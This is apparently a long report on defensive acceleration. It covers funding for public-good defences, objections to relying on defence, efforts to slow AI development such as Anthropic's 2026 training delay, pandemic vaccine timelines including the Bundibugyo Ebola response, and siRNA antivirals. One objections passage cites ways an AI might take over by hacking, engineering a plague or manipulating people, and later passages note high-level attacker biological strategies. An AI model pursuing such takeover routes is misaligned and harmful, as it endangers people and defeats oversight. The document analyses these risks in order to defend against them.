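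Some cyber defences attract plenty of private money because companies pay to protect their own computers. But markets supply too little of a defence when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A landlord who installs good air filters also protects everyone the tenants would have infected, but can charge only the tenants. Buterin adds a difficulty specific to d/acc, which aims to minimise central points of control, whereas many businesses make money by controlling something that customers need. He reports that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary.

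### Tools for speeding a technology up

Grants pay for research in advance, so they suit early work and small teams, but the funder bears the loss if the research fails. A prize pays only for success. It can attract people the funder has never heard of, but they need other money until they win. Faster regulation can save years at little cost if, for example, a regulator reviews trial results as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete file. It saves no time if the product doesn't exist yet, and people can die if the regulator goes too fast.

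An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. The best-documented example concerns pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a common cause of pneumonia. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying them for poor countries. Manufacturers agreed to a long-term price of no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return the donors' money raised the price of early doses to $7. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that more than 150 million children had been immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

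No comparable group of countries went without the commitment, so nobody can say exactly how many of those lives it saved. Manufacturers were also far along in developing the vaccines before the money was available. The result is good evidence that a purchase commitment can get factories built and doses delivered, but weaker evidence that it can lead to new inventions, so it suits defences that already work but lack buyers.

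Buterin has spent years on ways to fund goods that have no natural buyer. In quadratic funding, a central pool tops up small donations so that a project's total is the square of the sum of the donations' square roots. A project would receive $10,000 if a hundred people gave $1 each, but only $100 if one person gave $100. Organisers scale the payments down to fit the pool. The method rewards broad support, but Buterin accepts the criticism that it quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which software that many people depend on without noticing gets nothing.

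In his newer method, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. He chose narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models extend the jurors' answers to the thousands of comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the models that best match the jury's answers have the most influence on the result. Neither method measures how much risk a project removes, so a funder would still have to estimate that.

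Spending under the d/acc name has so far been small compared with the cost of a single large vaccine programme. Balvi, a fund that Buterin set up, supports open biomedical projects, and some of its grantees have built businesses on openly published work. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a London investor in new companies, started a programme labelled "def/acc" for founders of defensive companies. That autumn the first large d/acc event brought together people working on biology, software, physical defence and brain implants. In January 2026 Buterin announced that he had set aside 16,384 ether, then worth roughly $45 million, to spend over several years on open and verifiable hardware and software, including some for health. This funding overlaps with d/acc, but not all of it carries the name.

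The label alone tells a funder little. Buterin notes that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

### Objections to relying on defence

People may guess wrongly about who will benefit from a technology. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is sceptical of confident forecasts that AI will favour attackers, and points to a long-run graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a trend hints at some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. That seems right, because a weapon that makes attack easy may cause few deaths if the victims surrender or nobody dares to use it. If Tabarrok is correct, d/acc has a problem too, since a funder will find it hard to shift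 a balance that rarely changes.

A funder can partly avoid the problem of predicting a technology's net effect by choosing defences with simple mechanisms. An air filter will still remove particles whatever advances biologists make in the 2030s. A new method of designing proteins could help attackers or defenders, so a forecast of its net effect deserves much less confidence.

Another objection is that defenders have to succeed everywhere while an attacker needs only one opening. Buterin lists hacking computers, creating a plague and manipulating people as three ways an AI might take over. If defenders could block each of these 90 percent of the time, an AI that tried all three would get through about 27 percent of the time. This is most worrying when a single breach is fatal. But a plague that gets past one defence may still leave survivors, and a failed attempt may alert everyone to the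 next.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) reject defensive acceleration as an answer to widely available AI because they think some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. They would rather build an international "off switch" for AI development, and use it. They may be right about biology when the defence is a vaccine that scientists can start work on only after an outbreak, but they are less clearly right when it is filters and respirators. They also concede that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would not be a complete strategy.

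Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) raises the hardest objection to answer. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials. No affordable defence would have protected cities, and among millions of people some would have used the weapon. He concludes that if invention continues, devastation may at some point become extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance. Sotos likewise thinks defence against some biological attacks may be impossible in principle.

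Nobody has shown that such a technology is possible, but it can't be ruled out. If it is possible, d/acc would fail against it, and a funder would need some way to keep people from developing it. Surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes carries its own existential risk, a permanent worldwide tyranny, so it matters whether people can slow or avoid particular inventions by milder means.

### Whether anyone can slow a technology down

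The strategy assumed that slowing a technology is usually infeasible, which history only partly supports. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February replaced the moratorium with safety rules. In January 2012 influenza researchers paused experiments that made the H5N1 virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to wait 60 days but waited about a year. The US government withheld funding from some similar work from 2014 to 2017. These pauses did not require the totalitarian government that Kurzweil thought a ban would need, but they were temporary and covered a narrow set of experiments.

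Treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest bioweapons programme in history. Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Buterin counts non-proliferation as a success so far, but argues that such restraint "cannot work forever", because whoever cheats most cleverly gains an advantage.

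Slowing a technology seems to work best where few people can do the work, outsiders can see them doing it, and a cheat gains little. Advanced AI meets the first condition fairly well, since it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, but a cheat would gain a great deal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and the security around it. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by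 then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei's announcement still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The delay was real but had little effect on the timetable. The AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continued throughout, so Anthropic had delayed one step without stopping the work that leads to the next. Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build its successors. He suggested 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic will try 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126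 days*, modelled that measure too:

| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Both columns come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but none of these measures would gain nearly that much.

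Outsiders cannot check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. The author still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A voluntary delay like this shows that a leading company can slow one part of its work, but it is poor evidence that rivals will do the same.

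Amodei's main reason for refusing a pause is that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* casts doubt on this. It estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy and learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow, so the American lead might shrink without disappearing. That leaves room for a slowdown of months, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China.

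Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted one, in which a coalition led by the two countries would limit the scale of AI training and verify that members comply. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the two countries would pause advanced AI research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

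Defenders could also make use of a two-year pause. Refitting the ventilation in a country's schools and hospitals would take years, so a pause of two or three days would make no difference, but two years could cover a good part of the work.

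## Delivering a vaccine before a new pathogen has spread

Scientists can't finish a vaccine against a new virus until someone has found the virus, so nearly all the steps in Sotos's sequence come after that discovery. The fastest response so far was to Covid-19. Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days. Before Covid-19, clinical development and approval usually took about ten years, and only about 16 percent of candidates reached the market, according to *Enabling accelerated timelines for COVID-19 vaccine development and authorisation* (2022), a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity.

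Even this record was too slow to contain the pandemic, which had killed about 1.6 million people by the time Britain acted. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines against emerging diseases, has studied where the time went. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) gives these estimates for the main stages:

| Stage | Fast Covid-19 vaccines | Best practice at every stage | CEPI's 100-day plan |
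|---|---|---|---|
| Design, first batch, animal tests | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Large efficacy trial | about 16 weeks | 15 weeks | continues after first use |
| Filing and review | about 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 326 days at best | 250–300 days | about 100 days |

### From the first patient to authorisation

The 326 days don't include the time before anyone had a sequence. Doctors have to notice an unusual illness, a laboratory has to find the cause, and a government has to announce it, even though other countries may close their borders in response. The gap between the first case and the first report to the World Health Organization (WHO) was about three months for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 and one month for Covid-19. It was less than two weeks for the Ebola outbreak that began in Congo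 this year, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). Routine sequencing of sewage might shorten the gap further.

Design is now the quickest step in delivering a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, made the first batches within 42 days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming available, and injected the first volunteer about three weeks after that. Its scientists could move this fast because earlier work on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

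Moderna and BioNTech also used mRNA, a technology suited to working quickly. A conventional vaccine contains a killed or weakened virus, or pieces of one, which manufacturers grow in eggs or vats of cells and then purify. An mRNA vaccine instead contains messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins. Manufacturers make a strand that encodes one protein from the virus's surface and wrap it in tiny droplets of fat, which protect it and carry it into cells. The cells build the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it without exposure to the virus.

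For the next virus, only the sequence has to change. The droplets, the equipment and most of the process stay the same, and regulators can rely partly on safety data from earlier products. Vaccine makers call a reusable method like this a platform. BioNTech, which had set up its production line for cancer treatments, made its first experimental Covid-19 batches within a week, which normally takes several months.

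But mRNA is not the only fast platform. The University of Oxford's ChAdOx1 carries similar instructions inside a harmless chimpanzee virus. The Chinese company CanSino injected its first volunteer with a vaccine of this general type on 16 March 2020, the same day as Moderna. Large efficacy trials of two Chinese vaccines made from killed virus began several days before Moderna's and Pfizer's. A country that gives up mRNA therefore loses one of several fast methods, though making a killed-virus vaccine requires a factory that can safely grow the live virus in bulk.

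Trials took about two-thirds of the time. Researchers normally test a vaccine's safety in a small group (Phase I), its dose and the immune response in a larger one (Phase II), and its ability to prevent disease in thousands of people (Phase III). In Phase III, some volunteers receive a placebo, and researchers wait until enough people have fallen ill to show a difference between the groups. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines completed enough of Phase III for authorisation in about four months, compared with 26 to 48 months for a typical vaccine. Pfizer had enrolled 30,000 people by the 54th day of its study, and it prepared the data for analysis in 22 hours, which usually takes three to six weeks. Across the industry, companies cut the waiting time between tasks from about a year to less than three weeks.

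The epidemic sped up the trials because volunteers fell ill quickly. A trial takes longer where restrictions keep infections low. The main way to save more time is to authorise a vaccine based on the immune response in volunteers' blood and collect evidence of protection later. China did this with Sinopharm's vaccine on 22 July 2020, 193 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. CEPI saw no evident harm from such early approvals, but they are risky because a vaccine can produce antibodies that fail to protect or, in rare cases, make the disease worse.

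On the website Edge, Kurzweil complained about drug approval and called for the public to tolerate more risk. The experience of Covid-19 supports only part of his complaint. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer's vaccine within three weeks of the application, compared with the usual 12 months or so. Collecting the evidence that regulators require now takes far longer than reviewing it.

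### Making the doses and getting them to people

Companies saved more time by manufacturing vaccines before they knew whether they worked. AstraZeneca signed its first production agreements in April 2020 and began commercial-scale manufacture in early summer, during Phase II. If the trials had failed, it would have had to throw the doses away. Governments made this financial risk acceptable by paying in advance. CEPI wants a network of "warm" factories to speed up the response to the next pandemic. They would keep staff and equipment ready between pandemics and could switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks.

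Distribution was much slower than the science. The first injection outside a trial was given on 8 December 2020. A year later, 45.5 percent of the world's people had received two doses. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, found that 68.8 percent of people in high-income countries had been fully vaccinated, compared with 3.57 percent in low-income countries.

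COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines, was supposed to prevent this gap. Its first shipment to Ghana arrived in late February 2021, about eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. COVAX had too little money to secure early doses, and export bans then held up its suppliers. It had shipped a billion doses by mid-January 2022, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped to run it, but many countries had already been through their worst waves by then.

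Watson and colleagues estimated from officially reported Covid-19 deaths that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. Using excess deaths, which include deaths not recorded as Covid-19, they estimated 19.8 million, or 63 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. If every country had met the WHO's target of fully vaccinating 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021, the number of deaths prevented in low-income countries would have more than doubled. The researchers left out China and assumed that behavior would have been the same without vaccines. People and governments would probably have become more cautious as deaths mounted, so the true figure may be lower.

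Some people who could get a vaccine refused it or put it off. Better supply doesn't solve that problem, and trust is hard to build during an emergency.

### What each week costs

Suppose doctors detect a new disease when 100 people have caught it, the total doubles every seven days, and nobody takes any other measures. After t days the number of cases is

100 × 2^(t/7)

On day 100 there are about two million cases. The formula passes the population of the world at about day 184. In reality growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect, but by day 326 the epidemic has run its course. A vaccine as fast as Pfizer's would reach only those who had recovered or somehow escaped infection. Slower spread changes the result completely:

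| Doubling time | Cases on day 100 | Cases on day 250 | Cases on day 326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 million | epidemic over | epidemic over |
| 14 days | 14,000 | 24 million | about 1 billion |
| 28 days | 1,200 | 49,000 | 320,000 |

If other measures lengthen the doubling time to 28 days, a vaccine delivered in 326 days leaves fewer cases than one delivered in 100 days without those measures. If every patient infects two others a week later, preventing about 30 percent of infections is enough to lengthen the doubling time to 14 days, and preventing about 40 percent lengthens it to 28. Preventing half stops the growth. Isolation, distancing, respirators and cleaner air can all help prevent infections, and a vaccine programme without them is a poor defence against a fast-spreading pathogen.

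The example overstates the vaccine's benefit, because authorisation on day 100 protects nobody that day. A full immune response takes another two to three weeks, during which two million cases become 8 to 16 million if the total still doubles weekly. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* uses a model of Rio de Janeiro to estimate that starting vaccination 30 days earlier would have prevented about 45 percent of the deaths that occurred after vaccination began.

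Governments could also stockpile a vaccine that gives some protection against a group of viruses, and use it while they wait for a vaccine against the specific virus. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* modelled this for relatives of the Covid-19 virus. If the specific vaccine took 250 days, the stockpile cut the time under restrictions from 136 days to 51 without more disease. If it took 100 days, the stockpile shortened restrictions by only four days.

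### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic pathogen. The G7 and G20 governments endorsed the goal in 2021.

The plan relies on prototype vaccines. Fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in humans. For each of the most dangerous families, scientists would develop a vaccine against a representative member in advance, which would settle most questions about the target protein, the platform and the dose. When a related virus appeared, they would put its sequence into the prototype. This partly answers Sotos's point that nobody can prepare a vaccine for every variant, since the advance work applies across a family.

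Adapting and manufacturing the vaccine would take five weeks, and testing it would take another eight. Regulators would then take about a week to authorise it for the people at greatest risk. By then they would know that it produced a promising immune response, but not whether it prevented the disease. The plan cuts the time from 250 days to 100 mostly by moving the efficacy trial to after the first use. CEPI accepts that this would make sense only in a grave emergency and with safeguards agreed beforehand.

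Several parts of the plan don't exist yet. Immunologists often can't tell from an early blood test whether someone is protected, and results from one virus may not apply to related viruses. Companies also have little commercial reason to maintain vaccines against viruses that may never cause an outbreak.

*100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* cites an estimate that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented 8.33 million Covid-19 deaths, or 11.01 million with more investment in factories and health systems. *Pandemic preparedness and response* cites another estimate that the chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 within ten years is 27.5 percent, and that effective vaccines in 100 days would reduce it to 8.1 percent. The 8.1 percent figure is based on vaccines being rolled out by day 100, which is much harder than getting them authorised by then.

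Vaccination can start much sooner when a candidate vaccine is already available. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, the Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied more than 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine, and health workers began receiving it within ten days of the outbreak's declaration, according to *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*.

### The test in Congo

The mission faced a harder test this year, when a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, on 15 May. The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, but no vaccine existed because they had prioritised the more common Ebola virus, as Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains.

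The early steps went quickly. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses of Oxford's ChAdOx1 vaccine within two weeks of getting the materials. Volunteers received the first doses of the Oxford vaccine within 12 weeks and of Moderna's mRNA vaccine within 13. But on day 100 both vaccines were still in Phase I trials and regulators had authorised neither. CEPI found that researchers had almost no earlier data on Bundibugyo vaccines using these platforms and no quick way to measure the immune response. Laboratories held useful blood samples from survivors, but arranging to send them across borders took time.

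Oxford's vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, 197 days after the emergency declaration. By then Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). In 2020 Pfizer and Moderna reached the same stage 198 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The comparison is rough, because Covid-19 drew far more money and because people in Congo have attacked health workers, according to the Associated Press's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). Still, six years of preparation for fast vaccines did not noticeably shorten the time to the most important trial.

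This vaccine may still arrive in time to help, because the number of cases grew by only about a tenth between 7 and 30 November. Staff are offering vaccines to the contacts of known patients, a method that works when an outbreak is slow enough to trace. If cases had doubled every seven days, most of the world would have caught the disease before the efficacy trial began.

In its February strategy, CEPI (2026) called the mission achievable in the "not-too-distant future". The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), an independent assessment from January, found the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Most candidate products had stalled in early development, and funding was falling. Events in Congo fit the Secretariat's assessment better than CEPI's.

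### The American reversal

The United States paid for much of the research behind fast vaccines, and since 2025 it has withdrawn a large part of that support. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other viruses. In August it ended 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026).

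Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections such as Covid-19 and influenza. He preferred whole-virus vaccines and new platforms that would keep working as viruses mutate. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, called Kennedy's withdrawal of $500 million in vaccine development funding the most dangerous public health decision he had seen in 50 years, according to Euronews' *آر إف كيه جونيور يسحب 500 مليون دولار من تمويل تطوير اللقاح* (2025). Kennedy has a point that vaccines against changing respiratory viruses lose some of their power to prevent infection, but those vaccines still prevented millions of deaths, and being able to update a vaccine quickly is most useful when a virus is new or changing.

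Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, offered a different defence in February 2026. He supported the technology but argued that its makers had earned more than 50 billion dollars and "can fund their own research" (BioSpace, *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines*, 2026). But past profits give a company no reason to develop a pandemic vaccine that nobody has promised to buy. Moderna had said in January that it planned no new late-stage vaccine trials, citing growing opposition from American officials. Drew Weissman, a vaccine researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark that private money had replaced very little of the lost funding. CEPI has given Moderna 54 million dollars, about 7 percent of the value of the cancelled contract.

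Regulation has gone better than funding. In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, but agreed to eight days later. Its advisers voted 9 to 0 in favour in June, and in August it approved the vaccine for adults aged 50 and over (Myshko, 2026, *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine*). Moderna therefore has another licensed product to keep its factories running and its staff in practice.

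Public trust is harder to judge. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that official advisers weakened their support for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, a federal court blocked Kennedy's wider changes to vaccine policy, and the manufacturer Sanofi predicted slower growth in vaccine sales. Sales are only indirect evidence of trust, because they also depend on official recommendations. Conflicting official messages about vaccines are unlikely to help in an emergency, when people would have to decide quickly whether to accept a vaccine that lacks efficacy results.

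The reversal was a common-cause failure, because one government's change of policy set back dozens of projects that had seemed to be separate protections. It also leaves promising work without a sponsor, so a funder's grant may make more difference now than in 2024.

### Vaccines against a pathogen that could end humanity

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, set a similar target before Covid-19. Its *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* (2018) listed the ability to produce immunity to a new pathogen in fewer than 100 days as one of several that could together make a catastrophic pandemic much less likely. But someone trying to kill everyone could exploit the weaknesses of vaccines in ways that a natural virus does not.

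An attacker might release several agents at once. If there were five agents, and scientists had an independent 70 percent chance of producing each vaccine in time, they would have only a 17 percent chance of producing all five in time. Vaccine developers would also compete for the same factories, laboratories and trial volunteers.

A vaccine delivered in 100 days would come too late for a disease that spreads long before it causes symptoms. Suppose infections double every week and people spread the disease for ten weeks before they feel ill. When doctors find the first 100 patients, about 100,000 people are already infected. A hundred days later, when the vaccine is ready, well over a billion people would be infected.

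Some pathogens are also hard to vaccinate against. Researchers worked on HIV for four decades without producing a licensed vaccine, and an attacker might choose or design an agent that is similarly difficult. Hypothetical "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, might escape much of the immune system. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought scientists still had only a limited ability to predict what would produce immunity to a given pathogen. Drugs based on small interfering RNA are one proposed alternative, since they would not depend on the patient's immune response.

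Refusal matters most when a disease spreads easily. If each patient would infect R others and vaccination prevents a share V of transmission, the share of people who must accept it to stop an epidemic is

(1 − 1/R) / V

If V is 90 percent, 56 percent of people must be vaccinated when R is 2, and 89 percent when R is 5. Fear of a very deadly disease would probably persuade many people who refused a Covid-19 vaccine to get vaccinated. It might also keep workers at home, and a vaccine factory cannot run for long without staff, electricity and deliveries. A pathogen that kills quickly could close the factories before they made many doses.

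Much of this matters less if the goal is only to prevent extinction. A vaccine can lower e, the chance of extinction once a catastrophe is global, by protecting enough people to rebuild, even if it doesn't stop the epidemic. This needs far fewer doses. Pfizer's efficacy trial recruited more than 44,000 people and gave the vaccine to about half of them, so the trial alone immunised some 22,000 people before any regulator had approved the vaccine.

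But those 22,000 were scattered across several continents, and immunity alone would not have kept them fed. Early doses would do more for recovery if they went to whole communities that could support themselves, and to the people who run power, water and food supplies. Someone would have to choose these groups in advance and persuade them to accept an unproven vaccine.

Giving different groups different vaccines would also be wise. If each of three vaccines had a 60 percent chance of working, independently of the others, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one worked. Three vaccines aimed at the same protein could easily fail together, so the vaccines would need different targets as well as different makers. This defense would still fail if nobody could make a vaccine that works, or if people found the pathogen only after it had reached almost everyone.

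## RNA interference as a rapid antiviral

A drug that attacks a virus directly could help where no vaccine works. In the 2000s the Lifeboat Foundation hoped that RNA interference would provide such a drug. *BioShield*, by Maurer and other members of the foundation's scientific advisory board, put it first among the antiviral technologies to develop. The paper called these technologies "new and largely unproven", but concluded that "our goal is within reach" because scientists could already use RNA interference to block genes and could sequence a new virus within days.

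### How it works

Andrew Fire and Craig Mello described RNA interference in worms in 1998 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2006. To use it against a virus, scientists need a small interfering RNA (siRNA), a short double-stranded RNA that makes a cell destroy messenger RNA with a matching sequence. It works in four steps:

1. The siRNA, two paired strands of about 20 letters each, enters the cell. In nature, an enzyme called Dicer cuts such pieces from longer double-stranded RNA.
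2. A group of proteins called the RNA-induced silencing complex, or RISC, takes up the siRNA, discards one strand and keeps the other as a guide.
3. The guide strand pairs with any messenger RNA that has the complementary sequence.
4. A protein in the complex cuts the messenger RNA. Other enzymes destroy the pieces, and the complex moves on to another copy.

Without the message, the cell can't build the protein. If the virus needs that protein to copy itself, the infection slows or stops.

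siRNAs looked ideal as rapid antivirals because their chemistry stays much the same for every virus and only the sequence changes. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of colds that can be dangerous to infants, has a genome of about 15,200 letters, which contains about 15,180 overlapping 19-letter stretches that an siRNA could target. There are 4^19, or about 275 billion, possible 19-letter sequences, so a perfect match with a human gene is unlikely to occur by chance. Partial matches are a bigger problem, because seven matching letters near one end of the siRNA's guide strand can be enough to reduce a human gene's activity, and only 16,384 seven-letter sequences exist. Scientists can therefore design candidates in an afternoon and have them made within days, but they still have to screen them.

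### A near miss against RSV

Alnylam, an American company that specialises in RNA interference, tried the idea on RSV first. Its drug, ALN-RSV01, targeted the messenger RNA for a protein that wraps the virus's genome. Eighty-eight healthy men volunteered for a 2007 trial in London in which researchers would put RSV into their noses. Half received the drug as a nasal spray, and the other half received a salt-water spray. They took two doses before the virus, starting 32 hours ahead, and three afterwards. Three men dropped out before they received the virus.

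The usually quoted result comes from one laboratory test, which found infection in 44.2 percent of the treated men and 71.4 percent of the others. But Alnylam's *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled, Parallel-Group Study to Investigate the Safety and Efficacy* defined infection as repeated positive results on any of four tests. By that definition, the figures were 67.4 and 88.1 percent, a smaller but still statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial tested prevention under very favourable conditions, since few people outside a trial know a day in advance that they are about to catch a virus.

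Alnylam then tested the drug in people who had already caught RSV. In lung-transplant patients, the virus can set off bronchiolitis obliterans syndrome, a lasting loss of lung function caused by scarring of the small airways. In a trial of only 24 transplant patients, the syndrome appeared or worsened within 90 days in 6.3 percent of those who received the drug and 50 percent of those who did not, according to *Overview of the 3rd isirv-Antiviral Group Conference*.

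The next trial enrolled 87 patients at 33 hospitals and clinics, who inhaled either the drug or salt water once a day for five days in addition to their usual treatment. After 180 days, the syndrome had appeared or worsened in 6 of the 45 patients given the drug (13.3 percent) and 12 of the 42 given salt water (28.6 percent). The p-value was 0.052, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The main analysis in Alnylam's *A Multicenter, Multinational, Randomized, Double-blind, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* covered only the 77 patients whose infection a central laboratory had confirmed, and its p-value was also slightly above the limit, at 0.058.

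Halving the rate of a disease that destroys transplanted lungs would be an achievement, and a larger trial might have confirmed the effect. But the trial's statisticians had checked the results partway through to decide whether to enrol more patients than planned, and found the chance of success too low to justify expanding the trial.

Treatment seemed to work much better when it started early. Among patients who started within five days of their first symptoms, 8 percent of the treated group developed the syndrome or got worse, compared with 71 percent of the untreated group. Among those who started later, the figures were 16 and 19 percent. At most 20 patients started early, so one or two different outcomes would have changed their percentages considerably. Nobody is developing the drug any longer, according to *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Respiratory Syncytial Viral Infection*.

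### Ebola

The Ebola drug from the Canadian company Tekmira combined two siRNAs in a lipid nanoparticle, a fat droplet like those in mRNA vaccines. One siRNA targeted the enzyme that copies the virus, and the other targeted a protein that suppresses the patient's immune defences. The virus in the 2014 West African epidemic had a slightly different sequence, so Tekmira changed three letters to match it, the kind of quick redesign the forecast had predicted. *RNA Ebola Drug Clears Animal Study* (Akst, April 2015) reported that all three monkeys treated 72 hours after infection survived, while all three untreated monkeys died.

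A trial in people had already begun that March at a treatment centre in Port Loko, Sierra Leone. Dunning, Sahr and colleagues, who reported it in *Experimental Treatment of Ebola Virus Disease with TKM-130803* (2016), planned to treat up to 100 adults, the most the drug supply allowed. They had no randomised comparison group, so they planned to stop if it became clear that they could not show survival above 55 percent, a target based on the records of 1,820 earlier patients. They left out anyone who died within 48 hours of admission, because even an effective drug might come too late to help them.

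They reached the stopping point after treating 14 people. Two had died within 48 hours, and nine of the other 12 died later. The monkeys and the patients had received the drug under very different conditions:

| | Monkeys | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| First dose | 3 days after infection | about 12 days after infection |
| Virus in the blood at that point | up to 1 million copies per ml | about 2.2 billion copies per ml |
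| Daily dose | 0.5 mg per kg | 0.3 mg per kg |
| Lipid nanoparticle | a newer version, not yet tested in people | an older version |
| Survivors | 3 of 3 | 3 of 14 |

Earlier monkey experiments had hinted at the problem. With an older version of the drug, five of six monkeys survived when treatment began 24 hours after infection, three of six at 48 hours, four of six at 72 hours and none of six at 96 hours. Scott, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacokinetics of TKM-130803 in Sierra Leonean patients with Ebola virus disease*, later measured the drug in seven patients' blood. Molecules of siRNA outnumbered copies of the virus throughout treatment, so a low dose doesn't obviously explain the deaths. The researchers thought it more likely that the patients' organs were already too damaged to recover. However, the amount of drug in the blood may not reflect the amount inside infected cells,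 which nobody measured.

The trial didn't show that the drug was useless. In other studies, Ebola killed more than 90 percent of patients who had as much virus in their blood as the trial's patients. Dunning and colleagues would have needed about 90 patients in each of two groups to detect a rise in survival from 10 to 27 percent. An emergency drug may never be properly tested if it reaches patients only as the epidemic ends, and the centre admitted just one more patient with Ebola after this trial closed.

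### Why a matching sequence was not enough

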